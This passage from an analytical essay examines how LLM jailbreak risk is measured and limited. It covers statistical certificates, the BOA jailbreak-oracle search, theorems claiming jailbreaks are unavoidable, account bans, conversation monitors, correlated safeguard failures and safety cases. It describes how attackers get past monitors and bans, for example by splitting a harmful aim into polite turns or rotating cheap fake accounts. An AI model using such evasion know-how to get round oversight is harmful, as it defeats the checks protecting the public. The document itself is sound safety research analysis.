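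These models are all old now, but comparing the columns is still useful. Switching to the adaptive method made Claude Sonnet 4 look much worse and DeepSeek-R1 somewhat better. On chemical and biological requests, Claude's median interval was 0.1% to 10.6% for all four methods, which is the interval that one harmful conversation in 50 would give.

The 95% confidence accounts only for sampling error. It applies to each interval separately, and each model has 272 intervals, so up to about 14 of them could miss the true value. It also depends on GPT-4o's verdicts being correct. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies will flag nearly 10% of harmless five-message conversations, and several of the intervals for the safest models lie in this range.

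Wang and colleagues argue that certificates reveal risks that fixed tests miss. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the success rate of single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of request and method. But it exceeded the success rate of fixed five-message conversations by that much in only 22. Most of the first difference therefore seems to come from using conversations rather than from the certificate. However, a lower bound based on fifty samples is cautious, which makes it harder for the bound to exceed the fixed-conversation rate by five points.

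The adaptive method responds to refusals, but it chooses from 100 prepared questions by a fixed rule. The certified distribution doesn't include the conversations of a person who invents a new question or learns from one conversation how to start the next. Wang and colleagues accept that some catastrophic conversation probably exists for every model, so they certify a probability instead of trying to prove that none exists.

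### The jailbreak oracle

Another approach fixes the prompt and searches the possible replies. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) defines the jailbreak oracle problem, which is to determine whether any unsafe reply has a probability above a threshold, given a model, a prompt, a judge and the settings that control how the model chooses its words.

Any particular long reply is very unlikely, so the threshold depends on length. Lin and colleagues estimate the probability of a typical reply of the same length and usually set the threshold at one ten-thousandth of it.

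The program BOA first samples ten ordinary replies. If none is unsafe, it searches the tree of possible replies token by token. It extends a partial reply in several directions, has a judge score how close each continuation comes to a jailbreak, and explores the most promising branches first. Early in the reply, it gives unlikely tokens the same chance as likely ones, because safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens. It drops any branch whose probability falls below the threshold.

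BOA answers "yes" if it finds an unsafe reply, which serves as proof, and "no" if it searches every branch above the threshold without finding one. It can also run out of time before reaching either answer. Lin and colleagues allowed ten minutes for each of 128 harmful prompts on eight open models. Their percentages imply the following counts for two of the models.

| Model | Unsafe reply found | Ran out of time | Search exhausted |
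|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 89 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 53 | 58 |

BOA is good at finding unsafe replies. On the smaller Llama model, ordinary sampling found them for only 15 prompts with similar computing. BOA was much less effective at certifying safety, giving a conclusive "no" for only eight prompts on that model.

A "no" also guarantees less than it seems to, because the threshold applies to each reply separately. The chatbot could have a million differently worded replies that name the murderer, each with a probability of one in ten million. Each might fall below the threshold, but the chatbot would still name the murderer 10% of the time. The attacker cares about this total, the elicitation probability. Lin and colleagues describe their threshold as corresponding to a jailbreak about once in 10,000 replies, but the threshold is a fraction of a typical reply's probability,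 which may itself be tiny.

The result holds only for the decoding settings tested. When Lin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B sample from a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k sampling), even if some of those were improbable, BOA found unsafe replies to more than 90% of the prompts. For thirty prompts, BOA found no unsafe reply under the default settings but did find one under other settings.

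BOA requires the probabilities of possible next tokens after any partial reply. Ordinary users of commercial systems usually lack this access, but a developer has it and could use BOA to check known attack prompts for rare failures. In one test, prompts generated by TAP succeeded 13.3% of the time when Qwen 3 always output the most likely token, while BOA found an unsafe reply for 46.9% of them. But each search covers only one prompt, so every new attack prompt requires another search.

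### Are jailbreaks unavoidable?

Some researchers have tried to prove that a full guarantee is impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, which starts with a small weight α. Each sentence of a prompt shifts weight toward the component more likely to have produced it. If a prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad component, that component gradually comes to dominate.

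The theorem needs two assumptions besides a positive α. The bad component must behave badly on average after every possible prompt, with a score of at most γ on a scale from −1 to +1, where γ is negative. The two components must also remain distinguishable, so that each new sentence drawn from the bad component favours it by at least β on average, measured as the logarithm of a probability ratio. Then for any tolerance t there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + t, with a length in sentences of

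(log(1/α) + log(1/t) + log 4) / β

With α at one in a million, β = 2 and t = 0.1, a nine-sentence prompt is enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only three or four sentences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating n replies and returning the best-behaved one adds log(n)/β sentences.

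Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B. They couldn't extract an actual bad component from the model, so they trained a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and prompted the original with sentences the copy wrote. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences. This supports the theory for attitudes and personality, but less clearly for content such as technical instructions.

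The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a non-zero probability, which is broader than what the theorem covers. Suppose a chatbot named the murderer in one reply in a million, regardless of the preceding text. The behaviour would have a non-zero probability, but no prompt could make it more likely. The theorem does not cover this case because the chatbot has no separate component for a prompt to strengthen.

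*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) uses a statistical framework that splits each prompt into a concept, such as a forbidden subject, and a query, the way of asking about it. The attacker may change only the query. For a given concept, the model spreads its probability over n possible replies, and a prompt counts as a jailbreak if the harmful replies have a combined probability of at least p.

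Su and colleagues assume that safety training leaves harmful replies possible, and that the attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to a distance d towards the harmful region. They conclude that the attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a + d√(n − 1)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* grows with the share of possible replies that are harmful. The probability is over models drawn at random from those that training might produce. γ_s measures how strongly these models cluster, compared with an even spread, in the region so safe that the attacker cannot push a model out of it.

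The claim in the theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", depends on γ_s being fairly small. If the term in brackets after γ_s is 0.001, a γ_s of 10 gives the attacker at least a 99% chance of success, but a γ_s of 1,000 gives a lower bound of zero. Safety training is meant to produce the clustering that a large γ_s represents. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can move the probabilities, so it can't show that real attackers can.

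Both results concern the language model alone, while a deployed system usually has classifiers around it. If a classifier caught every harmful reply, the combined system would produce no harmful output, and the theorems' assumptions would no longer hold. Real classifiers make mistakes, but neither theorem shows that some prompt gets past both the model and the classifier. Wolf and colleagues' result for the best of n replies comes closest, but that system must return one of the replies, while a classifier can block them all. The evidence that attackers can beat good classifiers comes from experiments such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

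The theorems also do not limit how many queries an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues prove that a short prompt exists, but they construct it using a model of the bad component, which an outsider has to approximate. Several sentences of openly bad behaviour might also trigger an input classifier. Under Su and colleagues' definition, a prompt can count as a jailbreak with p set at one in 10,000, in which case the attacker would need up to about 10,000 attempts on average to get one harmful reply. A service that blocked the account after 50 attempts would usually stop this attacker, even though the model was formally jailbroken.

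### What a narrow certificate is worth

Defenders of certificates can reply that a narrow guarantee is better than an attack success rate alone. A company that reports a 2% success rate may not have disclosed how it chose the prompts or how many it tried. A certificate has to specify the source of the inputs, so another researcher can sample from that source and check the result. Its interval also shows how much of the result could be due to chance.

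This is a good argument for clearer reporting, though it depends on little formal machinery. The conversation certificates are confidence intervals for attack success rates, and anyone who describes their sampling and calculates an interval can provide the same information. Customers may also take the word "certificate" to mean protection against attackers in general. SmoothLLM's guarantee is more likely to mislead them in this way, because its scope depends on how fragile an unknown attack is, which a customer can't check in advance.

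As with the earlier tests, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If the judge is right, a lower bound of 72% on the attack success rate shows that an automated attack that needs few resources already works most of the time. An upper bound of 7%, by contrast, applies only to the certified process.

An upper bound would apply to attackers if the developer could keep their inputs inside the certified set. For example, the developer could replace the chatbot's text box with a menu of 500 questions, start a new conversation for each one, and test every question many times. Users could then send no other prompts. This could work for a simple customer-service tool, but a general assistant has to accept whatever people write.

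## Can risk be limited by watching and responding?

A developer who can't restrict what users write can still limit how long an attacker can keep trying. A failed attempt may teach the attacker something, but it may also alert the developer, who can close the account and fix the weakness. How much this limits the risk depends largely on what the attacker can do after losing the account.

### Success or a ban, whichever comes first

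Suppose the publisher of the detective novel bans accounts that seem to be attacking its chatbot. Each attempt to get the murderer's name succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability d. Let S be the chance that an account succeeds before the publisher bans it. The first attempt may succeed, with probability p. It may also fail without a ban, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), which puts the attacker back where they started. Therefore

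S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p/(p + d(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (p = 0.001) and a 5% chance of getting the account banned (d = 0.05), an account lasts about 20 attempts on average. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban, S, is about 2%. When p is much smaller than d, S is close to p/d, so doubling the chance of a ban protects the publisher about as well as halving the chance that an attempt succeeds.

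But the attacker can open another account. If each account independently has about a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success over 50 accounts is about 63%. A success takes 51 accounts on average, so the limit on risk depends on what an account costs.

Fake accounts can be very cheap. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the price of getting a fake account past a text-message check on online platforms. In the year to July 2025, that price averaged $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. At those prices, 51 checks would cost about $13 in the United States and $250 in Japan. An AI company can add other checks, such as requiring a payment card, so the real cost is probably higher.

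The publisher can also try to recognise the person behind the accounts. Suppose each ban has a probability q of stopping that person from ever returning. By the same reasoning, the attacker's overall chance of success is S/(S + q(1 − S)), however many accounts they can afford.

| Chance that a ban stops the person for good | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
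| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0% | 100% |

The model assumes that p stays constant, so it underestimates the publisher's risk. An attacker who learns from failures will raise p, and one who practises on another model can avoid many of the failures that lead to bans. Bans also do little against an attacker who already has a working technique. If p is 0.5, the attacker succeeds before being banned 95% of the time.

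Bans are more useful against easily detected searches for a new technique. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated search got past leading classifiers cheaply, but triggered so many flags that companies would probably have banned ordinary accounts running it.

### What do monitors notice?

The value of d depends on how often a monitor notices a failed attempt and how often the company then acts. OpenAI may respond to a suspicious account with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, reduced access or a ban. It doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't calculate d.

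Monitoring a whole conversation should help against attacks that escalate gradually, but a poor monitor may add almost nothing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up harmfulness scores from turn to turn. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in 12% of those and 15% of the rest. Random alarms at the same overall rate would have caught slightly more jailbreaks. The attacks divided a harmful aim into polite messages, so few individual turns looked harmful.

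Monitoring several conversations at once can reveal repeated probing. Earlier defences for image classifiers flagged accounts that sent many similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an attacker can evade this by using several accounts, while an honest customer who submits stills from a security camera may be flagged. Comparing queries across all accounts makes using several accounts less effective, but attackers have evaded at least one system that does this.

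### Can companies link the accounts?

The best public evidence on large networks of accounts comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network that resold access ran over 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the campaign's traffic with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

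Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, information attached to requests and infrastructure details. In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. Anthropic caught another while it was still running. So a company can link accounts, but these campaigns were conspicuously large, and someone who wants a few answers about a weapon leaves far fewer traces. Even for distillation, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from the available reports that monitoring across queries has probably worked only in hindsight so far.

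A banned user can also return unnoticed. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for breaking its usage policy. Eight months later, DW reports, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had a system for detecting banned users who come back. But it discovered the person's second account only after the person's name became public. The letter doesn't mention a jailbreak, but a company that bans jailbreakers faces the same problem.

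Identity checks make new accounts harder to open and easier to link. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, Anthropic may ask for government photo ID and a live selfie before granting access to certain capabilities. This should stop many casual attackers from returning. It works less well against stolen identities or a hijacked account that has already passed the check, a danger OpenAI includes in its threat model.

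The company that runs a model may not know how many people use an account. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can have thousands of customers behind one API account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each customer, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else, but it doesn't require them to.

### From safeguards to a safety case

A developer still has to show that these measures together keep the risk acceptably low. One way is to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from a British military standard. In a safety case, a developer may argue that its model can't do the dangerous task or that its safeguards keep people from misusing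 a model that can.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out an argument about safeguards for a hypothetical developer. The developer wants to show that its assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year. To do so, it has to defend four main claims:

- The only way the assistant could add too much risk is by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
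- The tests don't overestimate the safeguards.
- The developer will correct the problem within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

The argument doesn't require unbreakable safeguards. A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. It then estimates how many attackers would give up because of the extra time:

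P_after(r/Q + E(r)) = P_before(r/Q)

P_before is the chance that an attacker causes the harm after a given time without safeguards, and P_after is the chance with them. The attacker needs answers to r requests and would make Q requests a day without safeguards. E(r) is the extra time the attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and, without safeguards, would get them in 20 days by making ten requests a day. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 60 days instead of 20. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards cut the number who get this far by a factor of ten. The developer then multiplies the average chance of success by the number of attempts a year and the harm per success, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

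Clymer and colleagues evaluate account bans separately. Members of the main red team keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their total whenever it would have banned one. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The safety case therefore includes the time needed to get new accounts.

The developer also simulates what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. In the published example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need a long time to use the help they get. A one-month deadline therefore leaves time to repair the system or restrict access.

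The three-month figure comes from illustrative parameters, so it isn't evidence about any real model. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if someone posts it online. The case covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it leaves out governments and well-funded criminal groups.

Clymer and colleagues concede that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time if the harm happened quickly. The detective-novel chatbot is an extreme case because a single reply can reveal the murderer.

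### Does a longer chain stop the attacker?

OpenAI relies on a similar argument when it places safeguards along the chain of steps to severe harm. In biology, it is less worried about one reply getting past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help with problems specific to their work. In cybersecurity, it expects serious help to take dozens to hundreds of turns. If each turn needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially.

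How much bans limit the risk depends on whether an attacker can keep earlier answers after being banned. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers, with p = 0.001 and d = 0.05 as before. If each ban erased the attacker's progress, a single account would have to produce all ten answers, and the chance of that is about one in 10^17. If the attacker can keep earlier answers and continue from a new account, getting all ten takes about 500 accounts on average, ten times as many as getting one.

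Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. An attacker can save code and notes, but may have to reconstruct much of what the model was doing in a new session. Universal jailbreaks remove most of the benefit of a long chain, which is partly why OpenAI concentrates on blocking them.

### The mistake of multiplying the layers

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can similarly make a stack of them look much stronger than it is. Suppose a model's refusal training, input classifier and output classifier each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all three (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

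Now suppose that 1% of attacks use a technique that beats every layer, and that the layers miss the other attacks independently. Each layer can still have an overall miss rate of 5%, so testing each layer separately would give the same results as before. But the whole stack now fails on about 1% of attacks, 80 times the original estimate.

Without assuming how the layers' misses are related, the developer can claim only that the stack fails no more often than its best layer, which here fails 5% of the time. This limit applies only to the attacks in the test.

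OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that checks on the prompt and checks on the model's reply often miss the same attacks. The company tested how well its monitoring system flagged difficult examples with each type of check. The table converts OpenAI's reported shares flagged into shares missed and compares them with what we would expect if the misses were independent.

| Subject | Missed from the prompt | Missed from the reply | Both missed, if independent | Missed overall |
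|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the overall figure, but the figure presumably counts examples that neither check flagged. If so, the system missed about four times as many examples as it would have if the two checks' misses were independent. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the reply check barely reduced the misses. The examples were deliberately hard and included borderline cases, so the percentages don't show how often the monitor fails in ordinary use.

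OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. This is sensible, but separately trained systems can still share blind spots, especially if their developers expect the same kinds of attack. They may also share a component. In the GPT-5.6 monitoring system, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject and, if so, a slower model decides whether to block the reply. A harmful reply gets through if either one misses it, so the slower model reduces false alarms but can't catch anything the classifier missed.

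The most direct solution is to attack the complete system, as OpenAI did in its automated search for universal jailbreaks. Such a test can show that the layers fail together, and it doesn't require assuming that they fail independently.

### Patching and paying for jailbreaks

A developer can also shorten the time each jailbreak works. If attackers find six universal jailbreaks a year and each works for 20 days, the system is exposed for up to 120 days a year. If each works for one day, the system is exposed for up to six. This time is counted from when an attacker first uses the jailbreak, which may be long before the developer hears of it. Attackers also keep any answers they got before the patch.

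In an example by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. Anthropic's repair after the Fable 5 dispute took weeks, although that included government testing. Fast updates help only if the patch also covers close variations of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this by giving edited versions of a jailbreak to several red-teamers and seeing how much each red-teamer can still obtain.

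OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra shows the value and limits of patching. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found some that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added defences against those too and continued testing.

Bug bounties pay people to report weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers also buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever a novice could afford them. The seller can keep a copy, so the purchase limits the risk only if the developer can patch the jailbreak. Buying jailbreaks might also encourage more people to look for them.

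Existing bounties reach only some of the people who find jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want programmes that run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two with a narrow target. They also point out that looking for harmful replies breaks the companies' usage policies, so researchers may fear legal trouble if they report what they find. Strict account monitoring could make this worse, because a company could ban researchers before they have anything to report.

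### Who pays for false alarms?

Serious attackers are rare, so even an accurate monitor will flag mostly honest people. Suppose 10,000 of a service's 100 million users are attackers. A monitor that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000 will flag 9,000 attackers and about 100,000 honest users. Most companies would be unwilling to ban everyone it flags, and having people review all the cases would be slow and expensive.

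Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to the January edition. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. The number of mistaken bans could be higher, because some honest users won't have appealed. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how accurately Anthropic identifies jailbreakers.

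Blocking requests instead of accounts does less damage per mistake, but it can still make a model useless for legitimate work. When OpenAI measured this for security professionals, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a harmless demonstration of a vulnerability. It completed 92% for organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, which checks who they are and what they need. Such programmes can spare many professionals from false alarms, but an independent researcher may have trouble qualifying. OpenAI lets other users easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

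### How much monitoring will people accept?

A provider can link suspicious requests only if it keeps some record of them, but many customers pay for services that promise not to. Some API requests to Astra have no lasting conversation identifier, and OpenAI says its monitor for misaligned model behaviour can't join these requests into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation. A monitor for human misuse would presumably have similar trouble.

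Identity checks create another sensitive record. Anthropic says its contractor, Persona, holds users' identity documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also promises not to train its models on them. These limits reduce the privacy risk, but users still have to trust both companies with the records.

Companies also have to decide when to tell the police. OpenAI didn't report the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025 because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the same account today. A lower threshold may prevent some attacks, but it will also send the police more private conversations from harmless people.

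### Moving to another model

An attacker banned by one company can go to another. Companies can share warnings about accounts, as Anthropic says it did during the distillation campaigns, but nobody can ban people from a model running on their own computers. Anthropic also warns that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards. If their makers release them openly, some of the abilities that Claude's safeguards restrict will become available without them.

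Even perfect monitoring of one model can achieve only so much, because attackers can switch to another. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of causing some harm with an unprotected frontier model, 6% with the best open model and 2% without AI. Perfect monitoring of the frontier model would reduce the chance to 6%, not 2%, because the attacker would switch to the open model. If next year's open model raised the attacker's chance to 9%, the same monitoring would prevent only a quarter as much harm.
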